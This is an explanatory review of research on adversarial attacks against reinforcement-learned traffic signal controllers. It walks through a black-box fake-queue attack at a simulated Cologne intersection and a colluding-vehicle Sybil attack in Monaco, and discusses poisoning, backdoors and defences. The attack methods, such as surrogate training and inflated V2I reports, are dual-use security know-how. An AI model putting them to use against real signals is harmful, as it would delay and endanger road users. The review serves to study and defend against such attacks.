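# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement-learned traffic signals and connected vehicles

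## How learned traffic control works and where an attacker can enter

A traffic signal divides time among streams of vehicles that cannot safely cross an intersection together. Most signals follow a timetable or simple rules about detected vehicles. For about two decades, researchers have also trained signal controllers by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The same method can train connected automated vehicles, which drive themselves and exchange data with other vehicles or roadside equipment. Both systems act on data that outsiders can send or influence, and an adversarial attack exploits this. The attacker might report cars that do not exist or tamper with the training, either to slow everyone down or to get through faster.

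Nearly all the evidence on attacks against learned traffic control comes from simulation, because there are few real installations to study. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) describes learned signal control as largely undeployed in real urban networks.

### One decision at one intersection

In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) trained a controller to run the traffic signal at a simulated copy of a real intersection in Cologne. The intersection has four approaches (the roads leading in), each with two lanes controlled by the signal. Every ten seconds the controller receives two numbers for each of the eight lanes, the number of vehicles queuing and how long the first of them has waited. These sixteen numbers are its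 *observation*.

A traffic signal controller can get its traffic data from roadside detectors or from the vehicles themselves. In a vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) report, a vehicle sends its presence, position or speed to roadside equipment. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) studies signals that estimate traffic conditions by querying nearby vehicles.

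The *state* is the full condition of the road: where every vehicle is, how fast it is moving, where it is going, and what the signal is doing. The sixteen numbers in the observation leave out most of this, even which phase is green. A phase is a set of traffic movements that receive green together.

The *policy* is the trained rule that turns the observation into an *action*. Here the policy is a small neural network, and the action is a choice among eight phases. If the policy picks the phase already showing, that traffic gets ten more seconds of green. If it picks another, three seconds of yellow come first, leaving only seven of green. The policy receives the next observation after those ten seconds.

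During training, each decision also earns a *reward*. Saleh and colleagues add up the waiting times of the first vehicles in all eight lanes (W, in seconds) and the lengths of all eight queues (Q, in vehicles), and measure how much each fell over the interval:

reward = (W before − W after) / 200 + (Q before − Q after) / 40

The divisors put seconds and vehicles on a comparable scale. If W falls from 120 to 70 seconds and Q from 18 to 14 vehicles, the reward is 50/200 + 4/40 = 0.35. If the controller had instead given green to a nearly empty road, W might have risen to 160 seconds and Q to 20 vehicles, for a reward of −0.25.

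Training looks for the policy with the largest total reward over time, with each later reward counting 1% less than the one before it. A reward ten minutes ahead still counts for a little over half. Because each reward is the difference between two successive readings, most of the terms cancel when summed, leaving the congestion at the start minus 1% of the discounted total of all later congestion. A policy that maximises this total therefore keeps queues and waits short over the long run.

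The training method in this case, proximal policy optimization, tries actions, estimates whether each one turned out better than expected, and shifts the network towards those that did, while limiting how much each update can change the network. A second family of methods estimates the future reward of every available phase and picks the phase with the highest estimate. Saleh and colleagues trained the policy for 100,000 decisions, about eleven and a half days of simulated traffic, and then froze it. Without any attack, average waiting time was 5.3 seconds, against 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable in the same traffic. The size of this gap depends a good deal on how well the timetable is tuned.

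A frozen policy no longer receives rewards or learns from them, so it acts on the observation alone. If the observation shows twenty vehicles queuing on the north approach when there are only two, the network bases its choice on twenty. The drivers who wait as a result appear only as somewhat larger numbers in the next observation.

Other learned controllers differ in their actions, inputs and rewards. The one in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) keeps the phases in a fixed order and decides only how long each green lasts. It uses no V2I reports, which removes one route for false data, but false data could still enter through its sensors. In *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2026) penalise the level of congestion after each decision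 rather than its change. On a synthetic grid, their penalty combines queue length with waiting time so that the policy does not leave a few vehicles stuck on a side road. On a network modelled on Monaco, they dropped the waiting term because the irregular streets made it too erratic to learn from. Without that term, a driver stuck for ten minutes adds no more to the penalty at any one decision than a driver who has just stopped.

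### Timetables, detectors and learned rules

Conventional signals need much less information. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* divides them into pre-timed and actuated control. Pre-timed control, also called fixed-time control, repeats preset green times. It needs no detectors, so neither detector failures nor false reports can disturb it, but it cannot respond when traffic departs from the expected pattern.

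Actuated control follows fixed rules. When a vehicle crosses a detector on a road facing a red light, the controller registers a call for that phase. Once the phase turns green, it stays green for a set minimum. After that, each new arrival extends the green until a long enough gap between vehicles ends it. If vehicles keep coming while others wait on a conflicting phase, the green ends at a preset maximum. FHWA gives broken detectors as one reason for the maximum, because a detector that registers vehicles continuously would otherwise hold the green indefinitely. Fake vehicles produce much the same input as a broken detector, so the maximum also limits how much green time they can gain. In semi-actuated control, only the minor roads have detectors, and the signal stays green for the main road until the controller registers a call from a minor road.

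Many cities use adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS, which fall between actuated and learned control. These systems use past data and live measurements to adjust the length of the signal cycle and each phase's share of it.

An engineer can use a handful of settings to estimate the worst that a false call could do to an actuated signal. A learned policy's behaviour depends on thousands of network weights, so the practical way to find out what a false count does is to try it. Designers can still add conventional limits. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026), for instance, holds every green between 5 and 50 seconds in its experiments. Learned controllers of the kind described here also choose only among phases without conflicting movements, and separate hardware at real intersections blocks conflicting greens. The expected harm from deceiving a signal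 is therefore delay rather than collisions between streams of traffic given green at the same time.

### When many controllers learn together

In a network, each intersection is usually an *agent*, a decision-maker with its own local view. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains agents that act at the same time and affect one another, often for a shared goal.

The most basic connection between intersections is the road itself. Vehicles released by one signal arrive at the next, and a queue that fills its road blocks the intersection behind it, which traffic engineers call spillback. A bad decision at one signal can therefore disrupt traffic at a neighboring intersection, even if the controller there has perfectly accurate data.

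Messages also connect controllers to one another. In the experiments of Pei and colleagues, controllers receive counts of approaching vehicles from neighbouring intersections as well as their own. One type also receives how likely each neighbour recently was to choose each phase. Designers want coordination because, as *CoordLight* (2026) explains, agents that learn independently pursue their own rewards greedily, treat the others as part of the environment, and tend to settle on poor joint behaviour. Sharing information helps, but it also allows a false count at one intersection to enter the observations of several controllers.

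Many systems share one policy across intersections. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) trains a single network on experience from every intersection, and each intersection then runs that network on its own observation. A second network, the critic, evaluates decisions using information from across the road network, but only during training. Sharing a policy makes better use of training data, but it also means that an input that misleads the policy at one intersection is a good candidate for attacking the others, though the traffic at each will differ.

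Agents can also share a reward. On a grid of nine intersections, *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) gives each intersection a local score for higher speeds and shorter queues, and trains the common policy on the sum. The sum alone does not show which agent's choice raised or lowered it. If one agent behaves badly during training, all the others learn partly from the resulting drop in the sum.

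Learned traffic control can also involve vehicles. Zhang, Cui and Ma (2024), in *A survey on reinforcement learning-based control for signalized intersections*, reviewed signal control that draws on connected automated vehicles, and *A survey on RL based approaches for traffic signal* (2025) covers systems that control vehicle speeds together with the lights. In such systems, a vehicle supplies data, and everyone else on the road must also respond to its movements.

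### Where an attacker can enter

The data feed is the most exposed point. *MDRC* (2026), a study of defences against corrupted sensor data, models an attacker who alters the observation before it reaches the controller by adding noise, crafting changes that cause errors, or cutting off sensors. The attacker does not alter the controller's logic, parameters or training data, or the signal hardware. Where a signal relies on V2I reports, the attacker may not need to intercept anything, because vehicles are expected to send reports.

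Cryptographic certificates restrict who can send messages but do not guarantee that the messages are true. Qu and colleagues point out that a member of a colluding group might hold several certificates and so pass for several vehicles. A vehicle that exists only as a false identity in the data is called a *Sybil vehicle*. Saleh and colleagues assume an attacker with compromised credentials who can add phantom vehicles to a report but cannot erase the real ones or change reports from other roads. An attack that stays within such limits is called *realizable*.

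The controller is the next point of entry. An attacker who has taken over an intersection can choose its signal phases directly, without having to deceive the policy. In a network, the attacker can also send false messages to neighbouring intersections, and the effects spread further through the traffic.

Training is a third route for an attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or changes training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters, for example as a supplier who inserts malicious code. Either can plant a *backdoor*, behaviour hidden in the trained policy that appears only when a chosen trigger occurs. The attacker usually needs access twice, first to plant the backdoor and again after deployment to produce the trigger. In traffic, the second step could be easy if a few cars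 can produce the trigger.

Finally, an attacker can drive in a hostile way, such as by braking or blocking a lane. Every sensor reports this accurately, so checking the data for falsehoods does not help.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates attacks during training from attacks on a finished policy. If the finished policy no longer learns, false data mislead it only while they keep arriving, although the queues take time to clear. Poisoning during training changes the policy itself, so the effect lasts until someone notices and replaces the policy.

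Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the controller's internal parameters and can calculate which change in the observation will shift the decision most. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has no access to the controller's internals but can still record which phase follows which traffic, because signal lights are public. The attacker can then train an imitation of the controller on those records and use it to devise false reports, in the hope that they also work on the original. NIST also recognises gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's structure but not its weights. It justifies white-box research mainly as a test against the worst case.

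An attacker who knows every weight in the network may still be able to add fake cars on only one road. A white-box experiment that lets the attacker raise or lower any number in the observation therefore measures how sensitive the policy is, but not what someone at the roadside could do.

### What the experiments measure

Most of the experiments run in SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), a program that moves each vehicle individually using models of how drivers follow one another, change lanes and behave at intersections. Its outputs include most of the usual measures:

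| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Time at or below 0.1 metres per second | Slow, crawling traffic |
| Time loss | Time lost by driving below the ideal speed, including waiting | Unfinished trips, by default |
| Travel time | Time from entering the network to arriving | Unfinished trips, by default, and time spent waiting to enter |
| Throughput | Vehicles that get through in a given period | How long each one waited |
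| Collisions | Events that meet the simulator's collision rule | Crashes that the driving model rules out |

SUMO's defaults can make a severe jam, which is what an attacker tries to create, look milder than it would be on a street. As SUMO's *TripInfo* page explains, the program by default writes a vehicle's record only when it arrives. If an attack leaves a hundred vehicles stuck when the simulation ends, an average over finished trips omits them. Vehicles that could not enter because their first road was full appear under a separate measure, departure delay. By default, SUMO also treats a vehicle that has stood at the front of a queue for more than 300 seconds as gridlocked and moves it to the next free stretch of its route. Researchers can change these defaults, so figures from different studies are not always comparable.

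Saleh and colleagues average the accumulated waiting time of all vehicles in the network, including those still on their way, so their baseline of 5.3 seconds is not the delay a driver would experience over a complete trip. Because this baseline is so low, even a small increase in seconds is a large percentage increase.

Collision counts are even harder to interpret. The standard driving model in SUMO avoids collisions, and SUMO's *Safety* page lists ways to make them possible, such as switching off safety checks or having drivers ignore red lights. By default, SUMO registers a collision when the gap between two vehicles on the same road falls below a minimum, normally 2.5 metres, so the vehicles need not touch. It counts collisions inside an intersection only if the researcher turns on an extra check. Researchers can use these counts to compare an attacked system with an unattacked one under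 identical settings, but not to predict a crash rate.

Simulators also leave out parts of real traffic systems. SUMO has no built-in way to represent an accident or a blocked lane, so Nguyen and colleagues had to write their own, along with models of how drivers slow down and reroute. Simulations often omit the communication system as well. The Cologne experiment represents a false report as a number added to the observation, and doesn't model the radio link, which could fail, or roadside software that might reject the report.

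In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much such omissions matter without an attacker. They trained controllers in one simulated environment and moved them to another with a deliberate difference: noisy or failed sensors, delayed signal changes, restrictions on which phase may follow which, altered driving, or a different objective. Across ten networks modelled on five real locations, every type of difference worsened performance. Delays of 20 to 60 seconds between a decision and the change of lights did the most damage, and congested networks tended to lose the most performance. Random sensor failures did comparatively little damage, but an attacker could do more by choosing which readings to falsify and when. The second environment was also a simulation and had no pedestrians, so the benchmark shows that learned controllers are sensitive to these differences,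 but not how much performance they would lose at a real intersection.

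## One sender exaggerates its queue at an intersection in Cologne

An attacker can skew the data from the same lanes in the same direction at every decision, whereas random faults can affect any lane. Saleh and colleagues measured the delay caused by a weak attacker, who is on a single approach, has no access to the controller's parameters and can only exaggerate the queue on that road. Average waiting time rose from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds with up to ten fake vehicles on each of two lanes, and to 27.2 seconds with up to twenty on each.

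### The controller and the attacker

The target is the Cologne controller described above, which uses sixteen numbers to pick one of eight phases every ten seconds. *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, by Ault and Sharon, includes the intersection in a set of test problems built from existing simulations of two German cities, with traffic calibrated to each. About 2,015 vehicles an hour approach it, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Joint Control of Traffic Light Signaling* (2023). If they spread evenly over the eight lanes, one would arrive in each lane about every 14 seconds. Ten fake vehicles in a lane therefore look like more than two minutes of arrivals with no departures.

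The attacker is on the north approach and sees four of the sixteen numbers: the queue and the first vehicle's wait in each of the two northern lanes. Saleh and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows which phase the controller has just chosen, because a driver cannot always work that out from a single signal head.

The attacker can change only the reported queues in the two northern lanes, and can only increase them. The most it can add to each lane is a fraction of 40 vehicles, the figure the controller uses to scale queue lengths. Fractions of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 allow four, ten and twenty fake vehicles per lane, or up to twice as many across the approach. Saleh and colleagues leave the reported waiting times unchanged, but an attacker who can invent vehicles could presumably invent their waits too, which would probably make the attack stronger.

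### A copy trained from the roadside

As in other black-box attacks, the attacker first trains a second neural network to imitate the controller. The training data include only the queues and waits on the northern road and the phases the controller chose in ordinary traffic. Without data from the other three roads, this copy chooses the same phase as the controller 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a copy trained on all sixteen numbers.

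*Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks...*, a 2020 study of connected-vehicle signals, had already described an attacker who copies a signal by training a substitute on vehicle data and signal decisions, both of which an outsider can observe. Saleh and colleagues restrict the attacker to data from one road.

The copy shows the attacker how extra vehicles would shift the choice of phase. At each decision, the attacker takes the honest northern readings and finds the phase that the copy predicts for them. The aim is then to make that phase less likely, which means finding the false queues that maximise

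−log (probability that the copy gives to the phase it would have chosen on the honest report)

Because the copy is a neural network, the attacker can calculate whether a slightly longer queue in each lane would raise or lower this quantity. The attack moves each of the two queues a small step in whichever direction helps the attacker, keeps the result between zero and the limit, and repeats this ten times. With a limit of ten vehicles, each step is 1.5 vehicles, so ten steps in the same direction are more than enough to reach it. The attacker then adds the result to the report sent to the real controller.

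A selfish attacker can instead maximise the total probability of all phases that give the north approach a green light. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

The poor quality of the copy made little difference. An attacker with the 99% copy raised average waiting to 16.7 seconds at the ten-vehicle limit and 26.7 seconds at twenty. The attacker who saw only one road raised it to 15.4 and 27.2 seconds, so the one-road attack was slightly weaker at ten vehicles and perhaps slightly stronger at twenty. Saleh and colleagues formally tested whether the two attacks were equivalent to within two seconds, and the test did not show they were at either limit.

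### Who waits

At the ten-vehicle limit, average waiting on the attacker's own approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. On the other three approaches it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. (These figures cover only vehicles in the eight lanes that the signal controls. The overall average includes vehicles elsewhere in the simulated network, so it is not an average of the two.)

The cause is a shift in green time toward the north approach, whose share rose from 0.46 without the attack to 0.66 with it. This cut the share left for phases that do not serve that approach by more than a third, from 0.54 to 0.34. With twenty fake vehicles per lane, the north approach's share reached 0.72.

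Fake vehicles have this effect because they never drive away. When the northern lanes get a green light, the real queue there soon clears, but the next false report can still show ten vehicles in each lane. The policy responds as it would to a long real queue, keeping the light green or returning to green early. Meanwhile, real queues grow on the other roads, whose reports are accurate. The controller eventually serves those roads, presumably once their queues and waits are large enough to outweigh the fake ones. This would explain why drivers there wait about fifteen seconds on average rather than indefinitely.

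Saleh and colleagues found that the false reports made the signal switch less often, so time wasted on yellow does not explain the attack's effect. The controller changed phase at 54% of decisions with the attack and 82% without it, and yellow took up 16% of the time instead of 25%. The attacked signal therefore showed more green in total, but too much of it went to a road that did not need it.

The attack saved drivers on the north approach only half a second of their original 2.2-second wait, while drivers on the other roads waited more than eleven seconds longer. At this intersection the attack makes more sense as sabotage than as a way to save time, though a selfish attacker might gain more on a road with long waits.

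### How much the attacker needs to know

Saleh and colleagues also compared attackers with very different knowledge. The table gives the average waiting time in seconds across the network.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Ten per lane | Twenty per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random inflation | Nothing | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Always reports the maximum | Nothing | 17.5 | 28.4 |
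| Copy trained on one approach | Own approach and chosen phases | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Copy trained on all approaches | All reports and chosen phases | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| White-box, realizable | Controller's parameters | 17.0 | – |
| White-box, unrealizable | Controller's parameters | 56.4 | – |

The two white-box results come from a separate set of ten runs. In those runs, traffic waited 16.4 seconds under the attack with the one-approach copy and 5.2 seconds without an attack. The other rows are averages over eight runs.

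An attacker who adds the maximum number of fake vehicles to every report, without watching the signal or training anything, does as much harm as one who can calculate with the controller's own weights. This is because the realizability constraint only lets the attacker raise two numbers, each up to a fixed limit, which leaves very little to decide. Reporting more vehicles on the north approach generally gets it more green time, so the most damaging report is usually the maximum in both lanes. Saleh and colleagues found that the calculation with the copy mostly produced this same report.

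The copy did let the attacker lie less often, in 77% of decisions instead of all of them. Saleh and colleagues say it also lets the attacker choose between disrupting traffic and gaining green time. But they do not report results for the two aims side by side, and always reporting the maximum also put nearly all the delay on the other roads (18.3 seconds there, against 2.1 on the attacker's).

Choosing moments more selectively can even make the attack ineffective. Saleh and colleagues adapted a method from earlier work that attacks only when the controller's choice is close. By the copy's estimate, almost none of the choices were close, so the method changed only about 4% of reports and average waiting stayed at 5.2 seconds. They note that the method would need retuning for this intersection, so the result is little evidence of what a tuned version could do.

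Random inflation did roughly half the damage, possibly because it adds fewer vehicles, though Saleh and colleagues attribute the difference to its lack of structure. They do not specify whether the random numbers are spread evenly between zero and the limit, but if they are, a limit of twenty adds an average of ten vehicles per lane. Random inflation with that limit produced 16.2 seconds of waiting, close to the 17.5 seconds from always adding ten. With a limit of ten, random inflation also gave the attacker's own road the shortest wait of any method, 1.1 seconds.

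The attack that reached 56.4 seconds could raise or lower all sixteen numbers. Such an attacker can make a full road look empty, so the controller is unlikely to give it green. An attacker who can only send extra reports from one road cannot do this. Al Rafi and colleagues tested faults at the same intersection with a different learned controller, and their results give a rough idea of how harmful missing vehicles can be. Random noise in the readings raised average travel time from 55 seconds to at most 63, while lane detectors that failed and reported zero raised it to about 103.

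None of these attackers plans ahead. Each either chooses the false report that looks best for the current decision or follows a fixed rule. Irfan, Rahman and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, which learned how quickly to add Sybil vehicles to congest chosen approaches. Constant exaggeration was the worst realizable attack that Saleh and colleagues tried in the Cologne experiment, but they did not test an attacker of this kind, so a worse attack may be possible.

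### Other traffic levels and retrained controllers

Saleh and colleagues repeated the attack with 20% less and 20% more traffic, without retraining the controller. Average waiting times, again in seconds, were:

| Traffic | No attack | Ten per lane | Twenty per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lighter | 2.9 | 10.8 | 20.9 |
| Normal | 5.3 | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| 20% heavier | 8.3 | 17.4 | 26.3 |

Twenty fake vehicles per lane added between 18 and 22 seconds of waiting at every traffic level. The relative increase was larger on quiet roads, where the attack multiplied waiting by 7.1, than in heavy traffic, where it multiplied waiting by 3.2, mostly because waits on quiet roads were shorter to begin with.

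Heavier traffic did not make the twenty-vehicle attack worse, which is a little surprising. Real queues on the other roads may have grown fast enough to compete with the fake one sooner. Some vehicles may also have been unable to enter the crowded network, in which case the average would not include their waiting time. The paper does not settle this. The tests scaled traffic equally in all directions, so they do not cover a rush hour in which most vehicles come from one side.

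Because a single training run can produce an unusually fragile policy, Saleh and colleagues trained five more controllers the same way from different random starting points. Ten fake vehicles per lane raised their average waiting time from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. All five got worse, so the vulnerability is not confined to one set of weights. In each case the delay fell mainly on the other approaches, which averaged 11.3 seconds against 1.9 on the attacker's road.

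But under attack, the five controllers had average waits of 10.0 to 13.3 seconds, all below the original controller's 15.4 seconds. Nearly all the detailed results, including the comparison of attackers and the split between roads, come from the original, which is more fragile. For a typical controller trained this way, ten fake vehicles per lane roughly double the average wait rather than triple it.

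### Against a fixed timetable

False reports cannot affect a fixed timetable, which gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds at this intersection. The learned controller's average wait was shorter, at 28.4 seconds, even when the attacker always reported twenty extra vehicles in each lane. Only the unrealizable attack made waits longer than under the timetable. On these figures, a city that returned to fixed-time control to avoid fake reports would cause more delay than a realizable attack would.

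The reliability of this comparison depends on how the timetable was set, which Saleh and colleagues do not describe. Mei, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *LibSignal*, simulated the same intersection with two simple timetables. Average travel time was 257 seconds when each phase lasted 10 seconds and 109 seconds when each lasted 30. It was 50 seconds with a learned controller and 57 with MaxPressure, an unlearned rule that favours the phase with the largest difference between the queues before and after the intersection. These times cover whole trips, so they cannot be compared directly with 38.9 seconds of waiting, but they show that changing the timetable alone can cut travel time by more than half. If retiming halved the 38.9 seconds, waits would be shorter with the timetable than with the learned controller under the twenty-vehicle attack, though not under the ten-vehicle one.

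Aharoni (2026), in *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control*, found the same sensitivity in a simulation of part of central Tel Aviv, changing only the total green time in the fixed plan. In the heaviest traffic, cutting it from 60 to 40 seconds reduced the average time spent per trip from 1,397 to 473 seconds. The gain may be smaller on a real street, because the simulated drivers lost almost no time starting up at a green light, which makes short greens look better.

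Saleh and colleagues did not compare the learned controller with actuated control, which would have been a harder test. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* reports an average delay of 27.2 seconds with a learned controller, 41.5 with an actuated one and 50.7 with a fixed timetable. If actuated control in Cologne also caused about 50% more delay than learned control, an attack that doubled waiting would make the learned controller perform worse than an actuated signal receiving accurate data. An attacker might also send false calls to the actuated signal.

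The controller also performed unusually well when it wasn't under attack. Ault and Sharon tested four kinds of learned controller at this intersection, and even in each controller's best training episode, average waits ranged from 8 to 26 seconds. The two studies average waiting time differently, so a close comparison is risky, but the controller under the ten-vehicle attack may still have performed about as well as some learned controllers do without any attack.

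### What counts as a vehicle

Saleh and colleagues describe two ways an attacker could add fake vehicles to the lane totals that the controller receives. The attacker might control a device that reports the total for the whole approach, and would then need only one set of credentials and one false number. If the roadside system instead counts individual vehicles, the attacker would need a separate false identity for each fake one, up to twenty at the ten-vehicle limit. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one authenticated vehicle could pass for that many. The simulated delay is the same in both cases, but the second attack is far harder to carry out unless many drivers cooperate, as in Qu and colleagues' work on colluding vehicles.

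The controller also accepts every total without checking it. A queue that grows by ten vehicles in ten seconds, or that stays the same length through a long green, should be suspicious. Saleh and colleagues suggest checking how fast reported queues grow and whether reports from different approaches are consistent, but they tested no defence. They don't describe a maximum green time either.

The simulation had only one intersection, so the extra queues could not disrupt neighbouring signals, and there was no data from neighbours that might have exposed the false reports. The 28.4-second result also applies only to an attacker who can only send false reports, not to one who has taken over the controller.

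## Vehicles in Monaco collude to get green lights

The attack in Cologne saved drivers on the attacker's road only half a second each, because they already barely waited. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems*, by Qu, Tang and Ma (first released in 2021, with a journal version in 2023), simulated part of Monaco, where drivers waited longer. Thirty vehicles exaggerated their numbers to the signals they approached. Their average wait fell from 15.33 seconds to 1.15, while everyone else's rose from 25.31 to 40.93.

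### The signals under attack

The network has thirty signals run by MA2C (multi-agent advantage actor-critic). Chu, Wang and colleagues developed this method and tested it on the same streets in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (2019). Pei and colleagues still used MA2C as a benchmark there in 2026.

Each signal has its own policy and picks a phase every five seconds. Intersections have between two and six phases. In Monaco the policy receives only the number of vehicles within 50 metres of the intersection in each incoming lane, not their waiting times. The controller divides this count by five and caps the result at 2, so the policy gets the same input for any count of ten or more.

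Each signal also receives its neighbours' counts, at 75% of their normal weight, and their latest phase probabilities. Training penalises each signal for the queues at its own intersection, 75% of those one intersection away, 56% of those two away, and so on. This discourages a signal from clearing its own queue by sending traffic into a jam at a neighbouring intersection.

In Chu and colleagues' tests, the average delay at intersections was 23.5 seconds with MA2C and 60.7 seconds with a version that lacked the neighbours' probabilities and the distance weighting. A simple greedy rule, which gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles, averaged 65.5 seconds.

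Chu and colleagues intended the counts to come from detectors in the road, but Qu and colleagues' version takes them from vehicles' reports. The attack therefore exploits a data source that MA2C does not require.

### One car reports itself as ten

Thirty of the 493 vehicles in the simulation, about 6%, collude. Each can report itself as up to ten vehicles. If all thirty claim ten, the signals receive reports of 270 vehicles that do not exist, though not all at the same time or place. Saleh and colleagues classify the attack as realizable and note that it does not require the controller's weights.

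If Qu and colleagues kept the original scaling, a single colluder has a lot of influence. A car alone in its lane normally produces a reading of 0.2. If it claims to be ten cars, the reading rises to the cap of 2, which will usually get a green light. Seven honest cars in a lane on a conflicting road produce only 1.4.

These fake vehicles move with a real one, unlike the fake queue in Cologne. Once the colluder crosses the intersection, its false count leaves with it, and the signal can give the other roads a green light again. The colluder then repeats its false report at the next signal. Other drivers lose time because the green light lets one car through when it could have let several through, and because the false count also enters the observations of neighbouring signals.

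### Learning when to exaggerate

A colluder could simply claim ten at every signal. Qu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the group to choose its claims, with a system they named CollusionVeh. One part encodes the traffic situation, another interprets it for each vehicle, and a communication mechanism links the colluders. Training favours claims that save the group time.

Timing matters because colluders can delay each other. Suppose three are waiting in a lane on the north road and one on the east road. If all four claim ten, both lanes reach the cap, and the signal's input doesn't show which has more colluders. Serving the east road first makes three cars wait another five seconds each, fifteen in total, while serving the north road first makes only one car wait five. The group does better if the east car reports itself honestly and lets the others go first.

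That is a sacrifice for the driver on the east road. CollusionVeh can learn to make such sacrifices because it is designed to cut the group's total travel time, but a driver who cares only about their own trip would still claim ten. Real colluders would need a way to stop each other from cheating.

The colluders would lose little without a learned strategy. When every colluder always claimed ten, the group's average wait was 1.95 seconds, 0.8 seconds longer than with the learned strategy. This exaggeration achieved 94% of the saving. In Cologne, too, always reporting the maximum was enough.

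Results also varied widely across the five runs behind these averages. The fall from fifteen seconds to one or two is probably not due to chance, but the 0.8-second advantage of learning might be.

Coordination might be more valuable for avoiding detection. *Collaborative Attack Sequence Generation Model* (2024) used multi-agent reinforcement learning to train vehicles to cause congestion at connected signals. The coordinated attack caused 15% more delay than a single-vehicle attack with a 40% lower attack ratio, which is the paper's evidence of stealth. Those vehicles were trying to delay others rather than save time, so the figures do not apply directly to Monaco.

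### What everyone else pays

The colluders' average wait fell by 92.5%. Qu and colleagues report a 62.7% increase for other drivers, but the averages in their table give 61.7%. This difference is much smaller than the variation between runs.

Each colluder saved 14.18 seconds, and each of the other 463 drivers lost 15.62 seconds. In total, the colluders saved about seven minutes and everyone else lost about two hours, or 17 seconds for each second saved. The average wait across all 493 vehicles rose 56%, from 24.7 to 38.5 seconds.

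Even when the thirty vehicles were honest, they waited ten seconds less than the others, perhaps because their routes were shorter or had less traffic. Cheating therefore doesn't explain the whole gap between 1.15 and 40.93 seconds. Measuring its effect requires comparing each group's waits with and without cheating.

A 56% increase might still leave MA2C better than a simpler controller. If the delay in Chu and colleagues' tests rose by the same proportion, it would reach about 37 seconds, well below the greedy rule's 65.5. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different traffic and measured different things. The greedy rule would also be easy to deceive, because it acts directly on the largest count.

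### Why the gain shrinks as more drivers cheat

Qu and colleagues found that the benefit of colluding falls as more drivers join. A false claim works best when the drivers on the conflicting road are honest, and each new colluder makes that less likely. If 6% of drivers collude and they are spread randomly through traffic, the chance that five cars on the conflicting road include at least one colluder is 1 − 0.94⁵, or 27%, and it rises to 83% if 30% collude.

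If everyone claimed ten, every lane with even one car would reach the cap. The signal could no longer tell a busy road from a nearly empty one, and most drivers would probably wait longer than if everyone had been honest.

Cheating could keep spreading even though later recruits gain less than the first ones did. A driver deciding whether to join compares the wait they would have as a colluder with the wait they would have if they stayed honest, and honest drivers now wait longer than before. Cheating can therefore remain the better choice for each driver even after it has made nearly everyone worse off. It would stop spreading only if the advantage over honest drivers became too small to justify the effort and the risk of getting caught.

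*Pay for intersection priority* (Lin and Jabari, 2020) examined a similar incentive. In its simulations, connected vehicles report how much their time is worth, and the intersection's controller gives priority accordingly. Without payments, a vehicle always has a reason to exaggerate that value. Lin and Jabari expect that liars would then get priority, honest users would give up on the system, and the intersection would soon work no better than a traditional one.

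Lin and Jabari's remedy is to make the vehicles that gain time pay the ones that lose it. A driver who overstates the value of their time then risks paying more for priority than it is worth to them. When one driver lied and the rest were honest, the liar tended to end up worse off. Lin and Jabari also tried a driver who stops at the intersection on purpose to collect payments, and that driver lost out in every case they tested.

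But they did not test vehicles that report fake ones. If the system compensates every vehicle it delays, a fake one waiting at the red light could presumably collect money too. Payments would discourage this fraud only if the intersection could first verify which vehicles are real.

*Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes an intersection manager that does not use payments. It allocates passing times to autonomous vehicles on a first-come, first-served basis, under rules designed so that no vehicle gains by misreporting the time it wants. This mathematical result assumes that each vehicle makes one request, so it may not hold for a car that can make ten.

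Drivers have cheated signals in real life for the same reason. DC Velocity's *Let there be green light* describes a Colorado man who used a device meant for emergency vehicles to turn lights green on his commute. Police caught him after two years, and he was fined $50. According to an article on the Idaho Transportation Department's *Devices used by emergency vehicles* page, police and lawmakers in Washington State did not know how many drivers used such devices, which sold for $300 to $500.

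US federal law now allows up to six months in prison for unauthorised use of any mechanism that can change a traffic signal's phase time or sequence, according to the text on FindLaw. That wording is broad enough that it might also apply to false reports. But a penalty deters people only if they expect to get caught, and with a false report there is no device on the dashboard for police to notice.

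### Certificates, updates and anomaly detection

Qu and colleagues suggest stricter certificates, frequent policy updates and anomaly detection as defences. They tested none of them.

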